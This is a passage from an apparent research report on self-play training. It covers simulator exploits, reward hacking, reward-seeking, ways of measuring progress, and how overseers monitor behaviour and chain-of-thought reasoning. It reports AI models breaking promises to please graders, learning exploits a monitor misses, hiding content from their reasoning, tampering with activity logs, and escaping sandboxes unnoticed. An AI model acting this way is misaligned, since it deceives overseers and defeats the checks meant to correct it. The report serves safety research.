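A parasite's relative score, $x$, is its score divided by the best parasite's. If the best parasite beats every host it meets, $x$ equals a parasite's own win rate. The hosts' success rate against it is then $p = 1-x$, and its fitness is $4p(1-p)$, which is four times its learnability. The factor of four doesn't affect which parasites get copied, because Cartlidge and Bullock's algorithm only compares their fitness.

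Under this condition, both rules prefer the same opponents. When the best parasite wins less often, they no longer agree.

| Parasite's win rate | Four times learnability | Fitness if the best parasite wins 100% | Fitness if the best parasite wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

In the last column, a parasite is fittest if it wins 30% of its contests. If the best parasite in a later generation wins only 40%, the target win rate falls to 20%. Such drops may partly explain why parasites became too mild at this setting in Counting Ones. Learnability, by contrast, has a fixed target of 50%.

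The identity also doesn't show that 50% is the best target. Cartlidge and Bullock got better results in Counting Ones with a virulence of 0.75, which favours more successful parasites.

The win rate also measures different things for a population and for a single learner. Suppose a parasite always beats the weaker half of the hosts and always loses to the stronger half. It wins 50% of its contests and is very useful to the population, because it shows which hosts are better. But a single learner that always gets the same result against it has a success rate of 0 or 1, and learns nothing from repeating the contest.

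### Better opponents can also find more exploits

Regret and learnability both depend on the learners' scores, which include any reward from exploits. Suppose a flaw in the simulator lets players pass through certain walls. If the antagonist uses the flaw and scores 1, while the protagonist goes the long way round and scores 0.4, the regret is 0.6. PAIRED would then reward the designer for building more mazes with such walls until the protagonist learned to use the flaw too. Learnability can also favor exploitable tasks, because a task gets the highest learnability score when a trick solves it half the time.

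A stronger or more varied set of opponents can have the same effect. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared after the hiders had learned to defend against ramps, and it did not appear in most of the simpler arenas. The rock-paper-scissors bug would likewise be worth most against a league in which all three throws are equally common, because no fixed throw earns anything on average there. A league is meant to discourage strategies that work only against particular opponents, not exploits that work against everyone.

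This could be useful if the trainer wants to find faults. An exploiter agent could search the simulator for bugs before the main training starts. But the comparisons of opponents described here measured only strength, progress or variety. None of them counted environment exploits, so we don't know how much more often a better league finds them.

The most direct remedy is to fix the environment. A rule against passing too early stopped the first attack on KataGo, but no change to the rules of Go would stop KataGo from misjudging rings of stones. Each patch fixes one fault, which the trainer has to find first.

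Restricting actions can work even when the simulator has no bug. Viewers complained that an early version of AlphaStar won partly by controlling its units faster and more precisely than any human could. Before the league training described above, DeepMind limited it to 22 distinct actions every five seconds and made it view the map through a camera, as people do. This forced it to rely more on strategy. It also ruled out good strategies that need faster play, which DeepMind accepted because it wanted a fair comparison with people.

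Penalties are less reliable. The boundary penalty in OpenAI's food-protection game only delayed the strategy of trapping the seekers. Penalties that depend on a monitor detecting bad behaviour can also teach a model to use the exploits that the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead let the model learn from detected exploits, but confined those updates to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. Removing them could also prevent exploits that the monitor hadn't detected. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, and the models didn't train against each other.

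Changing the tasks can also remove the reward for an exploit. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a language model to investigate other models that had hidden behaviours. When each investigation was scored on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same model gave a more robust reward. The training also had to include models with nothing to find, because an auditor that always raises the alarm is always right if every target hides something. In the best version, these models made up half of each batch, so always raising the alarm would have been right only half the time, and the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

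Liu and colleagues likewise used harmless requests to discourage their defender from refusing everything. In both cases the researchers knew which shortcut they wanted to discourage and could create tasks where it failed. Adding variety at random might not have produced such tasks.

### Does variety encourage reward-seeking?

A broader range of tasks may favour another unwanted strategy, *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking with two examples. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it has no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

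Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a trainer runs 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases, so its relative advantage grows with the number of environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

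The same argument applies to careful reasoning and to reading the instructions, which also help in most environments. Variety favours general strategies, but whether the model learns one that the designers want depends on what else it can do and how much reward each strategy brings. Reward-seeking works better when the model can easily predict and fool the grader.

A trait can spread without causing success. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts mention the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to its reward, the share that mentions the grader rises to 26%, even if the mention did nothing to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this kind of selection inside a language model trained on school maths problems. For three internal features, the correlation with reward at the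 start was associated with the direction in which training pushed them. The size of the changes varied and was harder to predict.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training. A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which they disagree. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

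The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at improving its abilities, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents favoured completion | Broke it when they favoured honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

"Favoured" here refers to the grader's preference, so the late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even though its developers wanted something else. Across 14 coding tests, the model also tended to side with the grader more often as the run went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not just more responsive to whatever the documents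 told it.

In another test, Højmark and colleagues used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks during training. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. So learning an exploit in one setting may make a model more inclined to consider its grader's preferences in other settings.

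Højmark and colleagues doubt that more training tasks would remove the problem. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add cases where pursuing that goal lowers its score. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also scores well in those cases.

These results do not test the prediction about variety, because the early and late versions of o3 differ in how much training they had, and the researchers did not vary the range of tasks separately. The rise may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such rise. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

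None of these models trained by self-play either. The hide-and-seek agents had no concept of a grader, so the worry applies mainly to language models that write their own tasks. Those proposers earn reward by anticipating what a gate will accept and how a solver will score, which seems like good practice for reward-seeking. A direct test would train several copies of such a model with the same compute but different numbers of task types, and measure how far each copy's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. Until someone runs this test, it seems reasonable to keep varying the tasks, since narrow training has well-documented failures, but to deliberately include some where a known shortcut would fail.

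## Measuring whether training makes real progress

Nolfi and Pagliuca ranked their four ways of choosing opponents by testing the finished robots against opponents from other runs. Training scores would not have been enough, because when both sides learn, the reward reflects changes in both the learner and its opponents. Both sides can improve while the reward curve stays flat, and the curve can rise just because the opponents have got worse.

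Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such curves effectively meaningless as evidence of progress. But a score stuck at 0% or 100% is still a sign of disengagement.

### How a rating can climb in a circle

An obvious alternative is to play each new version against the one before it and turn the results into ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above its opponent should win a share

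$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of their games. A player that wins a share $P$ is therefore $400\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$ points ahead. A 90% win rate means odds of 9 to 1, which gives a gap of about 382 points.

Suppose a learner starts with strategy A and switches to B, which beats A in 90% of games. It then switches to C, which beats B in 90%, and finally back to A, which beats C in 90%.

| Step | Strategy | Rating | Predicted win rate against the original A | Actual win rate |
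|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | B | 382 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | C | 763 | 98.8% | 10% |
| 3 | A again | 1,145 | 99.9% | 50% |

Each step multiplies the predicted odds by 9, so after three steps the ratings predict 729 wins for every loss against A. But the newest player is a copy of A, so it wins only half its games. A short match against the original exposes the error, because a player 1,145 points ahead would have a 1.4% chance of losing any of ten games. An overseer could catch the problem a step earlier by playing C against A, since C loses nine games out of ten when its rating predicts that it will win 81 out of 82.

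Adding these games to the ratings solves only part of the problem. If every pair plays equally often, each strategy beats one rival 90% of the time and loses to the other 90% of the time, so all three get the same rating. The ratings no longer show false progress, but they wrongly imply that every pairing is even. The overseer therefore has to keep the result of each pairing as well as the ratings.

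### Local, historical and global progress

*The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of progress. All three involve comparing a new player with its ancestor by playing both against the same opponents. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* gives a practical test for each kind.

| Kind of progress | The new player does better than its ancestor against | Test opponents |
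|---|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents | Opponents from the last few generations |
| Historical | Every opponent met so far | Saved opponents from the whole run |
| Global | Every possible opponent | Opponents from independent runs |

The test for global progress gives only an estimate, because nobody can play every possible opponent. Testing against opponents from later in the same run is easier, but it gives only a hint of global progress, because those opponents descend from ones the player has already met. *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) attributes much of the confusion about coevolution to researchers treating the three kinds of progress as one.

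A player can beat an ancestor without having made progress in any of these senses. In Miconi's example, player A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats only A. Few people would call Z the better player. Establishing historical progress therefore requires matches against many opponents, although a single match against an ancestor can expose a loop.

Historical and global progress can also conflict. Suppose there are 100 possible opponents and training has included ten of them. The new player beats eight of those ten, and its ancestor beats six. Of the other 90, the new player beats 30 and the ancestor beats 50. Selecting the new player counts as historical progress, but it is a global step backwards because the new player beats 38 of the 100 opponents and the ancestor beats 56.

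Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* describes an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots that trained against past champions became better at beating their own ancestors, but in some conditions lost to robots that had trained without past champions. One possible reason is that each new champion makes up a smaller share of the growing archive of past champions, so the opponents become less novel over time.

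Miconi also describes a proof by Sevan Ficici that this conflict can arise even when the trainer never discards a player, if "better" means a higher average score. The conflict disappears if the aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, a mix of strategies that no other strategy can beat on average in a symmetric zero-sum game. But the trainer then has to keep every player and continue testing against all of them, which soon becomes impractical.

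### Plotting players against their ancestors

The usual picture of historical progress is the CIAO plot, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponents", which Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced in 1995. Cliff and Miller, in *Visualising Co-evolution with CIAO Plots*, give a simple recipe. For predators and prey, it works like this:

1. Save the best predator and the best prey of every generation.
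2. Play the latest predator against the saved prey from every generation up to its own.
3. Do the same for each earlier predator, which has fewer generations of prey to face.
4. Arrange the scores in a triangular grid and shade each cell, with darker shades for higher scores.

A second plot does the same for the prey.

The rock-paper-scissors population whose players kept switching to the best reply illustrates cycling. There is only one population, so its ancestors serve as the opponents. The table gives each generation's average score per round, rounded to two decimals.

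| Current generation | Against 0 | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | | | | |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.15 | | | |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.18 | 0.13 | | |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.15 | |
| 5 | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

The last number in each row is the result against the previous generation, which the newer players always beat. They lose to players from two generations back, nearly draw with those from three back, and beat those from four back. On a shaded plot, these results form diagonal stripes. If each generation were one point stronger than the last, the bottom row would be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the shading would darken steadily towards the oldest opponents.

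Cliff and Miller describe another pattern, limited memory, in which players do well against opponents from three to five generations ago but much worse against older ones.

### Tartan plots

Published plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles that they call tartan. None had regular diagonal stripes. A rectangle appears when both sides keep the same strategies for a while, and its edges mark sudden changes in strategy.

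Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations in three ways.

| Players | Do winners have more offspring? | What the players did | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three probabilities, one for each throw | Yes | Cycled regularly, about every 40 generations | Diagonal stripes |
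| Small programs that react to the opponent's throws | Yes | Cycled irregularly | Tartan |
| The same kind of programs | No | Drifted at random | Tartan |

A tartan plot can appear when players adapt to each other in cycles or when they drift without selection. An overseer needs to know which is happening, because cycling players need different opponents, while drift suggests that the scores no longer separate good players from bad.

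Cartlidge and Bullock told irregular cycling apart from drift by marking when the best player on one side mostly threw rock and when the best player on the other mostly threw paper. In the irregular cycle, paper always followed rock, although paper sometimes appeared without rock before it. Under drift, the two appeared in no repeated order. This check requires knowing which strategies to look for, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors but much harder in a complex game. Cartlidge and Bullock also show only one run of each kind, which they describe as representative.

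Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be more common than regular ones, because a population has to wait for a random mutation to produce each counter-strategy, and the wait varies. Their simulation of three competing strains of bacteria had all the strains present from the start, so there was no wait for mutations, and the plot showed clear stripes. Cliff and Miller welcomed the criticism of their method and called for better methods.

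### Predators and prey in a master tournament

A *master tournament* plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. The results fill a square grid, whereas testing only against earlier opponents fills a triangle. Nolfi and Floreano used this method in their 1998 paper *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution* to test simulated predator and prey robots in a walled arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sense objects only within 3 or 4 centimetres, and not at all from its rear left or rear right. A predator won by touching the prey within 500 time steps.

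Each side had 100 robots, which trained for 100 generations against the best opponents of the previous ten. If both sides had improved steadily, each would have beaten opponents from earlier generations, so one half of the square would have been mostly predator wins and the other half mostly prey wins. But even in the best of the ten runs, the two halves looked much the same. Performance rose for a while and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times in different runs, so the average over all ten stayed flat.

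The robots' behaviour explains why:

- Predators that chased caught prey that stayed still near a wall.
- Prey that kept moving fast escaped the chasers.
- Predators that waited caught the fast-moving prey when they came close.
- Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that waited, which made chasing useful again.

In the best run, the prey started moving fast at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. The predators learned to wait at generation 10, stopped waiting after 28 generations, and started again at generation 57.

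The prey also evolved a more general strategy. They circled slowly and fled when they sensed a predator, which gave them some protection against both predators that chased and those that waited. But this strategy evolved back into one of the simpler ones, possibly because a specialized strategy did better against the predators' behavior at the time.

Nolfi and Floreano then made two separate changes. One was to draw opponents from all previous generations, which raised average performance almost to the maximum and kept strategies more stable. This result is partly circular, because the tournament tested robots against the same pool of champions that their training opponents came from. Miconi compares this kind of test to judging an image classifier on its training images.

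The other change gave the prey a camera with a 220-degree view, so that they could improve their escapes instead of having to switch strategies. Both sides still trained only against recent opponents, but their average performance in the tournament rose. This is better evidence of progress, because most of the test opponents were not in the recent training pool. In the best run, however, the predators got worse over the last 20 generations.

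A master tournament can also recover a good player that training has discarded. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that fought for control of a cube, and ran a smaller tournament with only the champions of about every tenth generation. One champion from around generation 110 beat every sampled opponent from the 500-generation run. Training had replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent, and the other side soon evolved a way to beat the replacement.

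### Tests between separate runs

In a *cross-test*, players from one run face opponents from another. Miconi and Channon took 50 champions from each of four populations, with two populations coming from each of two runs. They then counted how many of the 150 champions from the other three populations each champion could beat.

The best two champions beat nearly all their opponents in the cross-test. Several others from the same population did much worse, though they also had perfect records within their own run. In the other run, one population included champions that had beaten every opponent they could have met, yet its champions did worse in the cross-test than those of a population with no perfect records. Any measure that used only one run would have ranked these two populations in the wrong order.

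Cross-tests can also compare training methods. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* calculates

$$c = \bar{F}(A_1, O_2) - \bar{F}(A_1, O_1),$$

where $\bar{F}(A_1, O_2)$ is the average score of ten champions trained with method 1 against ten opponents trained with method 2. The same champions play both sets of opponents, so $c$ shows which set is harder to beat. For example, prey trained with the Generalist method scored 0.27 higher against Archive predators than against Generalist predators, which means the Archive predators were weaker.

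These tests are demanding. Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that no earlier experiment in competitive coevolution had shown long-term global progress.

Passing a cross-test doesn't rule out weaknesses that all the runs share. Independent runs usually use the same simulator, learning method and type of network. Even separately developed Go programs shared KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones, so matches between them could have made them all look sound.

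### Costs

Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed the *dominance tournament*, which saves a new champion only if it beats every champion saved so far. In the example with three strategies, B joins A on the list, but C doesn't, because it loses to A. The list stops growing while the ratings continue to climb. This method needs far fewer matches than a full tournament, but it discards most of the history, and a long list is not proof of historical or global progress.

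The next table gives the number of pairings for a run of 500 generations. Each pairing may need several games if luck affects the result.

| Measure | Pairings to play | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from successive matches | 499 | Loops |
| Dominance tournament | Depends on how many champions it saves | Most of the detail |
| Ancestral plot for one side | About 125,000 | Weaknesses that no past opponent exploited |
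| Full master tournament | 250,000 | Weaknesses that no opponent in the run exploited |
| Master tournament with every tenth generation | 2,500 | Short-lived changes as well |
| Cross-test of ten champions against ten opponents | 100, plus the cost of a second run | Weaknesses that all the runs share |

The full tournament can require far fewer matches than training. Nolfi and Floreano's robots played 2,000 matches a generation, or 200,000 in all, while the tournament needed 10,000. But the number of tournament matches grows with the square of the number of generations, so at 2,000 generations the tournament would need as many matches as the training itself. Sampling every tenth generation cuts the number of tournament matches by a factor of 100, with little loss to an overseer who mainly wants to know whether later players are better than much earlier ones.

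### Exploits that count as progress

All these measures can detect learning that has stalled or gone in circles, but none of them measures how a player wins. Box surfing in hide-and-seek would appear as progress on an ancestral plot, and presumably also in a cross-test against hiders that had not learned to lock the boxes away. Calling it progress would be correct under the simulator's rules. An overseer could still use a plot to see when the seekers' results suddenly improved, and so decide which games to watch.

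The same problem affects language models. El and Zou (2025) measured success by a trained model's win rate against its untrained version, which amounts to testing it against a single earlier version of itself. By that measure, Qwen's social media posts improved, even though more of them contained false claims.

In the same year, Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring global progress by testing their defenders on new attacks. The tests exposed weaknesses that did not appear in the training scores.

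To run a master tournament for such a system, overseers would save copies of the attacker and defender at regular intervals and play every attacker against every defender. Twenty copies of each would give 400 pairings, with many requests in each, and the same judge would have to score them all. This judge should be different from the one used in training, as it was in Liu and colleagues' tests.

When a model writes its own tasks, overseers can test it on saved tasks instead of against ancestral opponents. A rising solve rate on the latest tasks may only mean that the proposer is writing easier ones. Training has made historical progress if later solvers do better than earlier ones on tasks from throughout the run. Tasks from another run's proposer would test whether the improvement extends beyond this run's tasks, provided an independent checker has confirmed the answers.

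## Watching behaviour, reasoning and internal representations

Tournaments and cross-tests show whether a player wins, but an overseer also needs to know how it wins. Recorded games can show this for any learner. Language models also write out some of their reasoning, and researchers can look for familiar ideas in the internal activity of any neural network.

### Grouping recorded games

Hand-chosen statistics, such as how far boxes move, require someone to guess in advance what will matter. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, describe a method that groups recorded games by behaviour without using rewards, labels or the players' networks. It trains two networks together:

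1. One reads a recorded game and compresses it into a short list of numbers for the whole group and another for each agent.
2. The other sees an agent's situation at each step, along with that agent's numbers, and predicts what the agent did.

Games with similar strategies get similar numbers, so they form clusters.

In one test, two agents earned the same reward for several combinations of positions. During one training run, one agent stayed in one region while the other kept switching between two, and the games alternated between two clusters even though both combinations earned the same reward.

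Omidshafiei and colleagues then took four saved versions of OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, one from each stage up to ramp defence. They recorded 100 games from each version, shuffled them and trained the method on them without the version labels. The clusters closely matched the four stages.

This test was easier than monitoring a live run, because people had already identified four distinct stages, and box surfing was not among them. A harder test would leave one stage out of the training data and check whether games from that stage fall outside the known clusters.

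The method also doesn't show whether a behaviour is wanted. In one cluster of games, a simulated cheetah ran forward by subtly vibrating its limbs. That could be an efficient gait or an exploit of the simulator, and someone has to look at it to decide. But watching a few games from each cluster takes far less time than watching every game.

Storage is another limitation. The hide-and-seek recording of each game had 100 numbers for each of four agents at each of 200 steps. At four bytes a number, that is 0.32 megabytes a game, or about 42 terabytes for 130 million games. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest saving only games that fall outside the known clusters, which would also give the overseer a list of games to watch.

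### Alerts on sudden changes

An overseer can also set an alert for when a statistic jumps. Suppose it varies between games with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a new behaviour raises it by $d$ in the games where it occurs. If a share $q$ of games contain the behaviour, the average rises by $qd$. The average over $n$ games has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a rise of three standard errors requires

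$$q > \frac{3\sigma}{d\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $d=\sigma$ and 10,000 games, the alert should catch a behaviour that appears in 3% of them. With a million games, 0.3% is enough.

Learners also change when they are only refining old strategies. If ordinary learning moves the average by $0.1\sigma$ between batches of 10,000 games, that is ten standard errors, and the alert will go off every time. Raising the threshold to $0.2\sigma$ stops these false alarms, but then the new behaviour has to appear in about 10–20% of games to trigger the alert.

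### A physical check and its false alarms

Physical checks compare a learner's movements with what its body should be able to do. Consider a simulated agent with a mass of 10 kg and motors that supply at most 200 watts. Its mechanical energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + mgh,$$

where $v$ is its speed and $h$ its height. In a tenth of a second, the motors can add at most 20 joules, so the check raises an alarm if $E$ rises by more than that.

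| Event within 0.1 seconds | Energy gain | Alarm? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up from 2 to 2.5 m/s by running | 11 J | No | Yes |
| The simulator throws it out of a wall, from 2 to 9 m/s | 385 J | Yes | Yes |
| Another agent rams it, from 2 to 4 m/s | 60 J | Yes | No |
| A new game starts with it standing on a ramp, 1 m higher | 98 J | Yes | No |
| Pushes itself along on a box, from 1 to 1.2 m/s | 2 J | No | No |

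Skipping the first reading of each game removes the restart alarms. Adding up the energy of everything that moves removes the collision alarms, because any energy one agent gains in a collision comes from the other. But the motors of four agents can together add 80 joules, so overseers could miss an exploit that gives one agent an extra 60 joules while the others stand still.

The check misses box surfing because the push is within the agent's normal strength. A momentum check would catch it. The total horizontal momentum of the agents and objects should change only when the floor or a wall pushes on them, and a surfing agent speeds up without any such push.

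In OpenAI's simulator, though, the momentum alarm would also go off during ordinary walking, because the movement rule pushes agents forward without pushing anything back. The same rule later made surfing possible, so an overseer who assumed the check was broken and switched it off would lose a chance to find the problem before any agent had learned to climb a ramp. Physical checks are therefore worth running on untrained agents, when an alarm can only come from the simulator or the check itself.

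Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose one reading in 100,000 is a false alarm. A game with four agents and 240 steps has 960 readings, so about 1% of games trigger an alarm by mistake. If a real exploit occurs in one game in 10,000, only about one flagged game in 97 contains it. If the exploit spreads to 10% of games, the share of flagged games rises from about 1% to 11%, and most of the alarms are real. A rise in the alarm rate is therefore more informative than a single alarm.

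Reducing a monitor's false alarms usually means it misses more real cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly revised an automated monitor for cheating in its evaluations to reduce false alarms, then tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had found. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

### Reading a model's reasoning

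Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a coding model changes a test, for example, its actions may not show why, but its chain of thought might include the explanation that the test was wrong or that changing it was easier than fixing the program. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from the time of GPT-5, says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

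Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if a reader can understand it and it includes the important steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties legibility and coverage, and proposes scoring them as an early warning. High scores don't prove that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, or that the model isn't writing to mislead its reader.

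Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, a risk that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses. The paper also notes that supervising the reasoning could make the reasoning safer, and calls for more research on the trade-off.

#### How reliable is it now?

Written reasoning had become less reliable by the end of 2026. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives several of the figures.

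Overseers who read a model's written reasoning can't find a mistake or a bad intention in a step that the model never wrote down. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous maximum among the models tested was about six minutes.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models do this unprompted.

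AISI also tested monitors that saw only a model's actions. It asked models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, but the model still refused in 64% of the trials. The 45% excludes these refusals, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

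Watching agents' actions cannot safely replace reading their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs a lot of reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

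The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. The researchers measured this indirectly, by how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to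 be harder to monitor this way.

Proposer-solver training uses reinforcement learning on model-written tasks, so it may increase this kind of control too. Wang and colleagues don't single out self-play in their summary, and the effect could depend on the type of model-generated data.

The decline need not be permanent. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards the model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. This result doesn't establish whether the improvement would survive further self-play, which matters to anyone who alternates self-play with this stage.

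For now, an overseer who finds a clear statement of bad intent in a model's reasoning has good reason to investigate. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour, particularly on tasks the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

### Will the reasoning stay in human language?

A model's language could also become harder to read without the model hiding anything. Wei and colleagues, who trained a model to plant and repair software bugs, argue that deep self-play is unlikely to keep a model's language human, even if it first learned from human text. Many languages are good enough for any given game, and some are more efficient than English because they need to cover only that game. For instance, two players who need only eight different messages can use one symbol for each.

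Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents communicated effectively in codes unlike human language. Human players in one language-learning game also stopped using standard language as they adapted to a computer partner, and software teams develop acronyms that outsiders can't follow.

They also point out that the best strategy against copies of oneself may work poorly with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. Self-play without human data does not train a learner to expect this.

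This argument is about what long self-play could do. Wei and colleagues trained their own model only briefly and don't measure any drift in it. The examples are also mostly about communication between players, whereas an overseer often wants to read reasoning that a model writes for its own use. No listener needs to understand that reasoning, so the pressure to keep it readable could be even weaker. But a model that starts with fluent English would have to find a better code through small changes that each earn more reward, which might not happen in a short run.

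An overseer can check whether a model's reasoning is becoming harder to follow by showing readers reasoning from versions saved regularly during training, on the same tasks and in random order. If readers find the later reasoning harder to follow, the language is drifting or the model is leaving out more steps. Separate scores for legibility and coverage would help tell these apart.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

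AlphaZero was trained without human chess games, so nothing in its training required it to represent chess as people do. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its network had learned human concepts. They used *probes*, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activity.

For each chess position $x$, a conventional chess program can calculate the value of a concept, such as how safe the king is. The researchers record the activity $z_l(x)$ in layer $l$ of AlphaZero's network and look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

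$$w \cdot z_l(x) + b$$

as close as possible to that value, while keeping most of the weights at zero. If the prediction also works on new positions, the layer contains information about king safety. The same test on the raw board shows whether the network has done some of the work. A concept that is easier to predict from the activity than from the board is probably something the network has calculated.

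Many human concepts passed this test. McGrath and colleagues repeated it for every layer and many saved versions to plot when and where each concept appeared. Many appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first its judgement of who was winning depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and the mobility of the pieces became important much later. Concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

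A probe can show an overseer that a network's internal representations correlate with a concept, but not whether the network uses that concept. AlphaZero's network could contain information about king safety without relying on it to choose moves. The probes' predictions were also incomplete, so the network's version of a concept may differ from the human one. KataGo might similarly have contained an approximation of whether a group of stones was safe that worked well in ordinary games but failed on large rings. A probe tested only on ordinary games could then have looked accurate.

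#### Concepts that people did not have

Probes can find only concepts that someone thought to test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for new concepts. They represented each concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that used as few dimensions as possible and were associated with AlphaZero's plans.

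The researchers then applied two filters. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and it had to be teachable, meaning that another AI could learn to use it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters.

In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn near the opposing king. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The four grandmasters who studied examples of AlphaZero's moves all became better at finding such moves.

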